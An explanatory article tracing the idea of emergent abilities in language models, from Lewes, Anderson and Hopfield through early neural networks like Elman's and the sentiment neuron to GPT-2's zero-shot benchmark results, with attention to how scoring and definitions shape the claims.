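# Emergent behaviour in language models: the history of an idea, from before GPT-2 to the present

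## What does "emergent behaviour" mean in a language model?

"Emergent behaviour" is a loose name for things a language model can do that its developers never set out to teach it. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, based on the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. Developers train the program on enormous amounts of text, and for most of that training they score only how well it predicts. Yet the finished program can often translate, add numbers or answer questions about history. Researchers disagree about how such abilities arise, whether they appear suddenly as models grow, and whether anyone can predict what the next model will do.

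### Predicting the next token

*Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". In the example, a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and predicts again. If it picks "all", the probability of "the" as the next word is 0.77. A chatbot writes a long answer by repeating this step hundreds of times.

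Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are one token, but the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers is 27 tokens.

A neural network, a very large set of simple, linked arithmetic operations, turns the preceding text into probabilities. Its parameters are the numbers that training can change. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Jurafsky and Martin say that models now range from under a billion to many trillions of parameters.

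The training data comes mostly from the web, plus books and Wikipedia. Hardly anyone wrote this text for language models, but it contains lists of questions with answers, sentences with translations, and documents with summaries. Much of the argument about emergence depends on the fact that training a model only to predict text therefore still exposes it to many worked examples of tasks.

Training resembles a game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described around 1950. A player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and hears the right answer after every miss. For a model, the correction is a small change to the parameters that makes the true next token more probable. The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token, and the loss is the average of these penalties over a text of $T$ tokens:

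$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

If the next word in the example was "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it was "that", the penalty is about 2.53. A model that gave the true word a probability of 1 would have a penalty of 0. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is $e^L$. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so, as Jurafsky and Martin warn, it is hard to compare between models that split text differently.

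Loss measures only how well a model predicts text, so to find out whether it can do a particular task, researchers have to turn the task into text. To test whether a model can judge if a sentence is favourable, for example, a tester gives it "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and checks whether "positive" or "negative" gets the higher probability as the next token. This is a zero-shot test, which means that the model has had no further training on the task and, as most people now use the term, sees no worked examples in the prompt (the text the tester supplies). A few-shot test puts a few solved examples before the question. The model's parameters don't change, so any improvement comes from the prompt alone. Researchers call this in-context learning, though "learning" may overstate what happens in some cases. Jurafsky and Martin report that examples with wrong answers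 can still raise a model's score, apparently because they show what sort of task it is and what form the answer should take.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a narrower set of data, which changes its parameters. After their main training, today's commercial models go through several more rounds, using instructions with suitable responses, pairs of responses where people or another model preferred one, and problems with checkable answers. So a current chatbot's ability to solve a logic puzzle may not come from predicting web pages alone.

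### Where the word comes from

In 1875, the Victorian writer George Henry Lewes used the word "emergent" for effects that nobody can trace back to their causes step by step. He did so in *Resultants and Emergents*, a passage from his *Problems of Life and Mind*. He called an effect a resultant if it could be worked out by combining its causes, as a planet's orbit can be worked out from its forward motion and its pull towards the sun. Water was an emergent because it is unlike both oxygen and hydrogen, and chemists of the time could not follow the process that turns them into water. Lewes thought someone might eventually find a formula for that process, but "till then we must regard the water as an emergent". The word therefore described partly the water and partly what chemists knew at the time, and it is still ambiguous in this way.

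Nearly a century later, the physicist Philip Anderson tied the idea to size in *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972). He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that someone who knows those laws can start from them and reconstruct the world. One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a small pyramid that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had observed it flipping at a measurable rate. Sugar molecules made by living things, with about 40 atoms, never flip. The same laws apply to all these molecules, but the sugars have a fixed handedness.

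The change in that series is gradual. Anderson also held that matter undergoes mathematically sharp transitions in the limit of very large systems. His most spectacular example was superconductivity, which physicists explained only about 30 years after they had all the laws they needed to do so.

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, asked whether computation could arise in the same way, from many simple parts acting together. His network consists of units that are either on or off, with a connection between each pair. Each unit, at random moments, adds up the strengths of its connections to the units that are on, then switches on if the total exceeds a threshold and off if it falls below. Hopfield set the strengths from the patterns he wanted to store. Units that mostly match across those patterns get a positive connection,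 and units that mostly differ get a negative one. If the network starts from a damaged copy of a stored pattern, it tends to settle into the whole one. Hopfield gave the example of a stored reference to a physics article, which the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" might be enough to retrieve in full.

In simulation, Hopfield's network of 30 units with five stored patterns reached the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time if no more than five units started out wrong. The capacity was about 0.15 patterns per unit, so a network of 100 units could hold around 15 before errors became severe. Hopfield called this memory "emergent" because no single unit contains a memory. But it was not a surprise, since he had chosen the connection rule to store memories, and it involved no sudden jump, since capacity grows in proportion to the number of units.

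Scientists outside AI still mostly use the word this way. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that runs from physics to sociology, defines emergence by novelty. A piece of gold is shiny, for example, but a gold atom is not. McKenzie writes that unpredictability and discontinuity often go with emergence, but that nobody has established that either is necessary or sufficient for it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, look for a simpler description of the whole that still predicts its behaviour, and they do not require abrupt change either.

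### Four claims under one word

Language-model researchers adopted the word "emergent" and gave it new meanings. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report that researchers have no agreed definition. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, counted at least four uses. Some people mean a property that nobody explicitly trained the model to have. Others mean nearly the opposite, a property the model learned from its training text, which Rogers and Luccioni point out simply describes training that worked. Others follow a 2022 definition and mean an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Still others add that the ability must appear sharply and unpredictably. These are separate requirements, because researchers may predict a sharp rise or fail to predict a gradual one.

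An ability is untrained if nobody set it as a training task, even if the training text is full of examples. Rogers and Luccioni give the case of ChatGPT, which produced plausible (and often illegal) chess moves, as one would expect given how many chess games are on the web. They distinguish this from a far stronger claim, that the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned the ability. They found no evidence for the stronger claim and no good way to look for it, because a supposedly new test question may closely resemble something in the data. The weaker claim is almost too easy to satisfy. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that programmers specify how a network learns but not what it will be able to do, so in this broad sense every ability of a neural network is emergent.

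When researchers say that a behaviour depends on scale, they mean the size of the training run, which they measure in parameters, training data or computing operations. Testing this requires models that differ in size and as little else as possible, and such models are fairly scarce. Google's PaLM (2022) had roughly 1,500 times as many parameters as its BERT (2018), but it also had more than 200 times as much training data and a different design. If PaLM does better, the comparison cannot show which change was responsible.

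An ability is abrupt if its score stays near chance over a wide range of scale and then rises steeply. Distinguishing a steep rise from a gradual one requires testing enough models of intermediate size. Rogers and Luccioni note that the commonly used models had about 13 billion, 70 billion or more than 150 billion parameters, and they expect that testing sizes in between would show many apparent jumps to be gradual.

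Unlike the other meanings, "unforeseen" describes people. It means that the developers did not predict the ability before they tested for it. Measuring the model cannot settle whether that is true, and the evidence would be a forecast dated before the test, or the lack of one.

One of these claims can be true of an ability when the others are false. Suppose a developer tests whether five models, ranging from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, can rewrite a recipe for four people to serve six, with every quantity right. Nobody has set this as a training task, but some cookbooks in the training text print dishes in both sizes, so the developer predicts that all five models will do about equally well. They do, and each gets 60% of the recipes right. The ability is untrained, but none of the other claims is true of it.

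Or the developer might train all five models on recipes and correctly forecast scores of 10, 25, 40, 55 and 70%. In this case the ability depends on scale, but it was trained deliberately, improves steadily and was expected.

It is harder to construct an example of an abrupt jump that doesn't depend on scale, because a score that leaps as models get bigger looks like dependence on scale by definition. But suppose the developer gives the recipe drill to only the two largest models, knowing what the result will be. From smallest to largest, the models score 0, 0, 0, 90 and 90%. The jump is sharp, but size has nothing to do with it if the same drill would have brought the smallest model to 90% too.

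An ability can surprise a developer even when the models were trained on it directly and the larger ones are no better at it. Suppose a contractor added recipe exercises to the fine-tuning data of all five models and the developer never checked the data. The developer would be surprised to see every model score 90%.

Descriptions of real cases often mix these claims, and evidence for one is then used to support another. A much-cited 2021 report described the few-shot performance of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". The first half of that phrase is about training and the second is about what people expected, and a reader could accept either without the other. CSET quotes a less careful example, a *60 Minutes* voiceover claiming that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". The fact that nobody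 expected a skill is evidence about forecasting, but it doesn't show that a system taught itself anything.

Sceptics can make the same mistake. After Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the reported jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that the 2022 work on emergent abilities had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". The analysis disputed only whether the abilities appeared abruptly. Even if it is entirely right, larger models may still do things that smaller ones cannot, and developers may still fail to predict those abilities. That unpredictability is probably what matters most to a legislator worried about dangerous abilities. The scoring methods that smoothed out the jumps are less reassuring on this point than the committee's wording suggests because, as CSET notes, researchers devised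 them only after finding the jumps.

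## What had language models learned unasked before GPT-2?

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, researchers had been reporting for more than thirty years that neural networks learned things nobody had taught them. Most of the early reports describe a single small network. They are fairly good evidence that networks gained some abilities without being trained for them, but very few compare models of different sizes, so they can't show much about the effect of scale.

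### The past-tense network

The best-known early case is a network that turns the stem of a verb into its past tense, though it is not strictly a language model. Rumelhart and McClelland described it in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986). Many linguists held that English speakers have an internal rule, "add -ed", and that children learn a language by working out such rules. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to show that a network could behave as though it followed the rule without containing it. They compared it to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern comes from balls of wax pressing against one another, even though the wax contains no statement of the pattern.

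The network has 460 input units and 460 output units. Each stands for a combination of features in three neighbouring sounds, and every input has a connection to every output, about 212,000 connections in all. Output unit $i$ adds up the strengths $w_{ij}$ of its connections to the inputs that are on, and switches on with probability

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_j w_{ij}a_j - \theta_i\right)/T}}$$

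where $a_j$ is 1 if input $j$ is on and 0 if it is off, $\theta_i$ is the unit's threshold, and $T$ sets how random the outcome is. Every connection starts at zero. In training, the network receives a stem together with the correct past tense. If an output unit is off when it should be on, its connections from the active inputs go up by a small fixed amount, and in the opposite case they go down.

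Rumelhart and McClelland first trained their network on the past tenses of ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and it soon did well on them. After ten passes they added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular. The network immediately began to favour forms like "gived" over "gave", and it took about 20 more passes to favour the correct irregular forms again. Children go through a similar sequence, from "came" to "comed" and back to "came". On 86 verbs it had not been trained on, the network got more than 90% of the sound features right, and its candidates for the past tenses of "weep" and "cling" included "wept" and "clung".

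The network was trained to form past tenses, but nobody gave it the rule. The dip was expected, since the simulation was meant to reproduce it. Rumelhart and McClelland were surprised, however, that the network added the ending twice for seven verbs, as in "typeded".

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince judged the same test results much more harshly. They counted 24 failures among the 72 unfamiliar regular verbs. For six verbs, including "jump" and "pump", no candidate was strong enough to count as an answer. "Mail" came out as "membled" and "tour" as "toureder". Rumelhart and McClelland had stressed that the correct form was among the strong candidates for 60 of the 72. Both counts are right, because the network often produced a correct and an incorrect form together, and Pinker and Prince gave no credit for that. So even in the 1980s, a network's apparent ability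 depended partly on how people scored it.

Pinker and Prince also traced the problem to the network's lack of anything that stands for "any stem". A rule applies to any verb stem, whatever it sounds like, but the network has only responses tied to particular sounds, so a verb with unfamiliar sounds may produce no strong response.

They also objected to the dip, according to Kirov and Cotterell's *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018). The dip appeared because Rumelhart and McClelland had switched from training on ten mostly irregular verbs to 420 mostly regular ones. The ratio of regular to irregular verbs that a real child hears stays about the same. Rumelhart and McClelland had admitted in 1986 that they exaggerated the switch, but they argued that a young child's vocabulary does grow explosively at some point. Whoever is right about children, the network's size stayed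 the same, and its sudden change came from a sudden change in its training data.

Kirov and Cotterell repeated the past-tense experiment with a modern recurrent network of a type designed for machine translation. They trained it on 80% of a list of 4,039 verbs, with no built-in knowledge of sound features. It got 98.9% of the regular verbs in the test set right, but only 28.6% of the irregular ones. Its errors on the irregular verbs came from treating them as regular, as a person would with an unfamiliar verb. Pinker and Prince were therefore right about the 1986 network, but it seems they were wrong to expect the same problems in neural networks generally.

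In a later comparison of the two theories, McClelland and Patterson wrote that rules predict sudden acquisition and networks predict gradual, and that the observed pattern is gradual. A sharp jump would therefore have been evidence against the people who first argued that language-like behaviour could emerge from simple units, which looks odd today. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it "not clear who 'won'", although researchers had by then absorbed the network's core ideas into many areas of the study of language.

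### Elman's network and the parts of speech

The past-tense network needed someone to supply the right answers. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Elman trained networks to predict what came next in a text, so the text itself supplied the answers. This makes Elman's networks much closer to today's language models, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared GPT-2 with them in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020).

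In one experiment the network predicted each next letter in a string of 4,963 letters. A program had made the string by writing 200 sentences with 15 words and running them together without spaces. After training, the network's error was high at the first letter of a word, fell as the word went on, and rose again at the start of the next. The errors roughly showed where words began, although nothing in the input marked it.

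In a second experiment it predicted words. The network has 150 hidden units between its input and its output. At each step they receive the current word and also a copy of their own previous values:

$$h_t = f(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the code for the current word, $h_t$ is the list of hidden values, $W$ and $U$ are connection strengths that training adjusts, and $f$ keeps the values within a fixed range. Since $h_{t-1}$ depends on $h_{t-2}$, the hidden values can retain some information about words further back. Another set of connections turns $h_t$ into a prediction of the next word.

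Another program wrote the training text, 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate" and "cat move", using a vocabulary of 29 words. Each word's code was a string of 31 digits, with a single 1 and the rest 0s, so the codes contained no information about whether "cat" was more similar to "mouse" than to "smash". The network went through the resulting stream of about 27,500 words six times.

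The network could not predict every word correctly, since many different words can follow "woman". Elman therefore compared its output with how often each word followed the same sentence opening in the text. The cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, which is 1 when they are proportional, averaged 0.916.

To see how the network did this, Elman froze the connections, ran the text through once more and recorded the 150 hidden values at every word. Averaging the records for each word gave 29 lists of 150 numbers. Elman then applied hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar lists first, then the most similar groups, until all are in one tree. The verbs and nouns formed two separate large branches. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, and the animals into large and small. The verbs split by whether they needed an object.

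Tony Plate warned that the averages for two nouns might look alike even in a network that had learned nothing, because nouns tend to follow the same sorts of words and the hidden values depend heavily on what came before. Elman responded by clustering all roughly 27,000 individual records instead of the averages. The tree kept its shape, and no occurrence of any word appeared on another word's branch. This is reassuring, though perhaps not decisive. A more direct test would be to cluster the same network's hidden values before training and see whether the nouns still group together.

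Elman also replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", throughout a fresh set of sentences. The network had never received the code for "zog", and its connections were still frozen, but "zog" ended up in the same place relative to the other words as "man" had. In one respect this anticipates in-context learning, since the network's only information about "zog" came from the surrounding words.

The noun and verb groups were untrained in the weak sense, because nobody labelled words as nouns or verbs for the network. But Elman had put the categories in the data by generating the sentences from templates such as "human noun, eating verb, food noun". He also cautioned that the network had no access to what the categories meant. James McClelland, who co-wrote the past-tense work, compared the network's task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

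*Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) trained a network of Elman's design on strings of symbols from a finite-state grammar, a small set of rules for which symbol may come next. The network was trained only to predict the next symbol, but it could learn to tell perfectly whether a string obeyed the grammar. None of this work tested whether a bigger network would do something that a smaller one couldn't.

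### Word vectors and single units

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) give a different origin for emergent abilities in language processing. In a footnote to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, the paper behind the 2022 definition, they write that such abilities "could go back to" work by Miller and colleagues in 2004 and by Percy Liang, one of their co-authors, in 2005, "or earlier". They don't explain the choice, but the likely reason is that both works took groups of words that a program had formed from unlabelled text, to make the text more predictable, and used them to help find names in sentences. This supports calling the ability "untrained", but it is hardly evidence of an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack.

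Word vectors are a more vivid example. Each is a list of numbers that a network learns to associate with a word, much like Elman's averages. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues took the vectors from a recurrent language model and found that simple arithmetic on them could solve analogies. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave an example that Marcus quotes: start with the vector for Paris, subtract the one for France, add the one for Italy, and the result is Rome. This was surprising because the training task contained no analogies, yet a relation like "capital of" corresponded to roughly the same difference between vectors in every case. Mikolov and colleagues tested the vectors on grammatical analogies such as "good is to better as rough is to what?" The arithmetic failed on most of them but got almost 40% right.

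In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) looked at individual cells inside language models that predict one character at a time. The models were LSTMs, recurrent networks with memory cells that can hold a value for many steps. They found that some cells tracked recognisable features of the text, such as the length of the current line or whether the text was inside quotation marks or brackets.

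Such a cell would lower the loss because a closing quotation mark is likely only after an opening one, which may be a hundred characters back. Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTMs with n-gram models, which predict from a fixed stretch of preceding text too short to reach that far, and traced the LSTMs' advantage to this kind of long-range structure. Nobody had specifically trained the networks to track quotation marks, but doing so is part of predicting text well. *LSTMVis* (2016), a paper on a tool for inspecting such networks, says it was still unclear whether they discovered phrases, grammar or topics on their own.

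Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found something closer to meaning. At OpenAI, they trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units only to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes. (A byte is one character of ordinary English.) Training made a single pass through the data and took about a month on four graphics processors. The model reached 1.12 bits per byte, the same uncertainty as a choice between slightly more than two equally likely bytes at each step.

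They then ran labelled reviews through the model, recorded the values of its 4,096 units at the end of each one, and fitted a simple classifier to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones using those values. The classifier relied heavily on one unit. On a standard set of IMDB film reviews, that unit was mostly high after favourable reviews and low after unfavourable ones. A cut-off on its value alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly. Using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.88%, so one unit held almost everything the model had retained about sentiment. The best system at the time, which did use sentiment labels in training, scored 94.09%.

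The unit also affected what the model wrote. When Radford and colleagues fixed it at its positive extreme, the model produced reviews like "Best hammock ever!" At the negative extreme it produced complaints, although some contained cheerful sentences. A correlation between the unit and sentiment would not by itself have shown that the model used the unit.

"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" called it an open question why the model represented sentiment so neatly. The paper suggested that knowing whether a reviewer is pleased helps a great deal in predicting the rest of the review, and that the arithmetic of LSTMs may favour putting one concept in one unit. It also described the sentiment unit as a scaled-up version of Karpathy's cells.

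The researchers wanted a good representation of sentiment and had picked the training data for that purpose, so it was no accident that the model learned one, but finding it in a single unit was a surprise. The choice of data also limited the result. On Yelp reviews, which are about businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. Even with the full dataset it reached only 95.22%, just behind a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases. The model did badly on a test of whether two picture captions mean the same thing. The paper's summary says that such features appear given "sufficient amounts of capacity, training data, and compute time", but the sentiment scores come from one model, so they can't show how much capacity was sufficient.

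### Whole tasks without training

The sentiment unit is useful only with labelled reviews, which are needed to find it and set the cut-off. A few researchers had tried a stricter, zero-shot test before 2019.

In 2015 Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le trained a network to produce the next line of a conversation from the lines before it. It could answer some factual questions without a database, so the facts must have been in its parameters. Radford, Wu and colleagues note in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper on GPT-2, that Vinyals and Le could offer only sample answers and no score, because there was no good set of test questions. The evidence was therefore thin, since picked examples can show that an ability exists but not how often it fails.

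In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le scored language models on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." They replaced "it" with each candidate, "the trophy" and "the suitcase", and chose the version to which the model gave the higher probability. The comparison can use the probability of the whole sentence or only that of the words after the replacement, here "is too big". The second method avoids penalising a noun for being rare.

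According to the GPT-2 paper, the previous record on this test was about 64%, clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. But the standard set has only 273 questions, so a gain of a few points means only a few more correct answers. The ability may also not have been entirely untrained, because Trinh and Le got their best results from a model trained on web pages they had selected for their similarity to the test questions. Radford and colleagues called this a pragmatic way to do well on one task, but avoided it for GPT-2 because they did not want to assume which tasks the model would face.

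OpenAI's first GPT, also from 2018, had about 117 million parameters. Its developers built it for fine-tuning, and most of their paper is about how well that worked. But they also tested the model on several tasks at different points in its main training, before any fine-tuning. For sentiment, they added the word "very" to the end of a sentence from a film review and checked whether "positive" or "negative" was the more probable next word. The scores rose steadily as training went on, with no abrupt jump. These results are some of the first evidence that zero-shot ability depends on scale, but only in the sense of more training, because they follow a single model and don't compare small models with large ones. The improvement didn't surprise the developers, who ran the test to check a hunch that a model learns to do tasks because doing them helps it predict text.

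The clearest case of an unforeseen ability came from a model that Peter Liu and colleagues at Google trained in 2018 to write Wikipedia articles from source documents. Reading its output, they noticed that it had also learned to translate people's names from English into other languages. They did not measure this systematically, so there is no accuracy figure. The model probably learned to do it because Wikipedia articles often open with the subject's name in a second language or script, and imitating those openings requires producing the second version of the name.

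In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues mention Karpathy's cells as an earlier example of interesting learned behaviour, then call the name translation "more inspirational" for their own work. This is probably because people would normally build and train a separate system to translate names, whereas a cell that tracks quotation marks mainly helps the model predict text.

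## What could GPT-2 do without being trained for it?

The Wikipedia model's translation of names was an accident that nobody measured, but Radford and colleagues deliberately looked for such abilities in GPT-2. They trained the model only to predict web text, then gave it standard tests that other researchers had written for specialised systems. GPT-2 set records on some tests and barely beat trivial methods on others. Its translations from French were poor, but better than the researchers had expected given their training data.

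### Why predicting text might teach tasks

A conventional system learns one task. A translation system, for example, estimates $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$, the probability of each possible French sentence given an English one. The formula doesn't mention translation because the system never does anything else. A general system might have to translate a paragraph, summarise it or answer a question about it, so its output has to depend on the task as well:

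$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$$

Engineers often built a separate component for each task. In 2018 Bryan McCann and colleagues instead put the task into words, and trained one model to do ten tasks this way. In their format, a training example for translation is a single sequence containing "translate to french", the English text and the French text, in that order. An example for reading comprehension contains "answer the question", a document, a question and its answer.

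A language model's probability for a whole text $x$, with tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$, is the product of its probabilities for the tokens:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

If the text is one of McCann's translation examples, multiplying the factors for the French tokens gives the probability of the output given the input and the task. So a program that predicts such sequences well enough must be able to translate, even though nobody has marked which tokens are the answer.

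The same reasoning applies to the loss. Say the example has 5 tokens of instruction, 20 of English and 25 of French. Supervised training, in which the developer marks the right answers, counts only the penalties on the 25 French tokens. Language-model training counts all 50. A model with the lowest possible total must also have the lowest possible penalty on the French, because otherwise it could improve there and lower the total. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that this describes an ideal model, and that the practical question is whether training can get a real one close to it. In their early experiments with text laid out this neatly, sufficiently large language models learned several tasks at once, but much more slowly than with supervised training.

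Web pages are messier, but people often demonstrate tasks on them without meaning to. A reporter quotes a politician in French and adds an English translation, or someone ends a long forum post with a one-line summary. The researchers speculated that a large enough model would learn to infer which task a passage demonstrates and carry it out, because this helps it predict what comes next.

One objection to this argument is that such passages are rare. If one token in ten thousand belongs to a translation, even perfect translation barely lowers the average loss, and a small model will probably do better using its parameters for more common patterns. This is a reason to expect a model's size to affect whether it learns to translate.

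The approach also avoided the need to build training tasks by hand. The two most ambitious attempts to train one model on many tasks had used 10 and 17 tasks. Radford and colleagues suspected that a model might need hundreds or thousands before it could generalise to new ones, and building that many would be very hard.

### WebText and the four models

OpenAI's researchers wanted a large and varied training set, so that it would contain demonstrations of many tasks without anyone having to choose them. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, was big enough, but much of it was unintelligible. Paying people to filter pages would have been expensive, so the researchers relied on Reddit users' votes instead. They collected the pages that users had linked to, keeping only links with at least three karma, the score a post earns from other users' votes.

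This produced 45 million links. After removing duplicates and cleaning up, the researchers had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text, which they called WebText. It includes no links from after December 2017. They removed Wikipedia, since many test sets use text from it, and filtered out pages that were not in English. The language filter was used because of concerns about the model's capacity, according to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on GPT-3.

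OpenAI published only a sample of WebText, so outsiders built an imitation, OpenWebText. *OpenGPT-2* trained a copy of GPT-2 on a dataset of this kind and reported similar perplexities on most test sets. This suggests that GPT-2's skill at predicting text didn't depend on anything peculiar to OpenAI's data, although it is weaker evidence about the individual tasks.

All four models in the study are transformers, a kind of network Google researchers introduced in 2017. A recurrent network like Elman's has to carry information from earlier words forward in its hidden values, whereas each position in a transformer can draw directly on all the earlier ones, up to a limit of 1,024 tokens in GPT-2's case.

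Radford and colleagues gave the models' sizes as 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1,542 million parameters. OpenAI later noted, alongside the published code, that its original counts "were wrong due to an error". By August 2019 OpenAI was using the figures 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million. The error was about 6% for the smallest model and 1% for the largest, so it doesn't affect any of the conclusions, but it explains why the same model appears under two different names in later research. In the 2019 paper, "GPT-2" means only the largest of the four. (OpenAI released the models one at a time, smallest first, because it was worried about misuse.)

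The four models had the same training data and nearly the same design, although the researchers tuned one training setting, the learning rate, separately for each. Comparing them still shows the effect of size far more clearly than comparing PaLM with BERT, or comparing the single networks that earlier researchers had studied with each other.

### What the tests found

The paper describes every test as zero-shot. Brown and colleagues later called that term potentially ambiguous, because the prompts often contained demonstrations. The translation and trivia prompts included solved examples, so people would now call those tests few-shot. The reading comprehension prompt contained earlier questions and answers from the same conversation, which at least showed the model what an answer looks like. The other tests had no examples.

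The table gives the main scores. The human scores for LAMBADA and Winograd come from OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2.

| Test | Solved examples in the prompt | GPT-2's score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | None | 52.66%, or 63.24% with a word filter | Previous record 59.23%; people over 95% |
| Winograd schemas (ambiguous pronouns) | None | 70.70% | Guessing 50%; previous record 63.7%; people over 92% |
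| News summaries | None, only the hint "TL;DR:" | 21.40 ROUGE | Three random sentences 20.98; best system 32.75 |
| CoQA (questions about a document) | Earlier turns of the conversation | 55 F1 | People 89 |
| French to English | Sentence pairs | 11.5 BLEU | Best system trained without sentence pairs 33.5 |
| English to French | Sentence pairs | 5 BLEU | Word-by-word substitution, slightly higher |
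| Natural Questions (trivia) | Question and answer pairs | 4.1% | Commonest answers 1.0%; systems with search 30–50% |

GPT-2 did best on tests that closely resembled its training. Radford and colleagues measured how well it predicted text from eight datasets that other researchers used to compare language models. It beat the record on seven without training on those datasets, while the earlier record-holders had mostly trained on the dataset they were tested on. It did much worse than the record on the eighth, the One Billion Word Benchmark, whose creators had shuffled its sentences so that a model gets no help from the surrounding text.

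LAMBADA, another test of prediction, requires a model to supply the last word of a passage. The passages were chosen so that people need at least 50 tokens of context to get the word right. Earlier language models had reached 19% accuracy, and GPT-2 reached 52.66%. Most of its mistakes were words that could have come next but could not have ended the sentence. When the researchers blocked stop words (very common words like "the" and "of") as answers, the score rose to 63.24%. This change added more than ten points without making the model better at following a story, because it provided a clue that the sentence was about to end. As Brown and colleagues note, an ordinary language model is not given this information.

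The comparison with the previous record of 59.23% is also not quite like for like, because the system that held it could choose only words that had already appeared in the passage. For 19% of the questions, the answer is not in the passage.

The researchers tested GPT-2 on the Winograd schemas using Trinh and Le's method. It answered 193 of the 273 questions correctly (70.70%), 19 more than the previous record. The standard error is nearly three percentage points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

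To get summaries from GPT-2, Radford and colleagues gave it a news article followed by "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read"), which people online often put before a summary. They let the model write 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences of its output. They scored these summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Averaged over three versions of ROUGE, GPT-2 scored 21.40, while three sentences picked from the article at random scored 20.98. The random sentences did slightly better on the version that counts pairs of adjacent words. Copying the first three sentences of the article scores 31.55, nearly as much as the best specialised system, because journalists tend to put the main points first.

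GPT-2's summaries read like summaries, but they often focused on the end of the article or got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. Removing the hint "TL;DR:" while keeping the same model and articles lowered the average score by 6.4 points, to 15.03. This is good evidence that GPT-2 had learned what kind of text follows "TL;DR:", even though it wrote that text badly.

CoQA consists of conversations about a document, in which a question may depend on the ones before it (the whole question may be "Why?"). The prompt was the document, the conversation so far and "A:". To score an answer, F1 combines its precision $P$, the share of its words that are in the human answer, with its recall $R$, the share of the human answer's words that it includes:

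$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the human answer is "137,000 km" and the model answers "137,000", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67, or 67 on the table's scale. GPT-2's average of 55 matched or beat three of the four baseline systems, which were trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. A system built on BERT was already close to the human score of 89.

F1 can mark down good answers because it measures how many words they share with human answers. One document describes the 2008 Olympic torch relay, and the question is whether the relay climbed any mountains. GPT-2 answered "Everest", which most readers would accept, but it would score zero because the human answers were "yes" or "unknown".

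A system can also score fairly well without understanding much. Radford and colleagues looked through GPT-2's answers and found that it often relied on simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document. A score of 55 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-2 understood a little over half of the questions.

The translation prompt listed pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence" and ended with a new English sentence and an equals sign. BLEU scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human translation. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU when translating into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its equivalent in an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 when translating into English, better than several 2017 systems that had learned to translate without sentence pairs, but only about a third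 of the score of the best such system in 2019.

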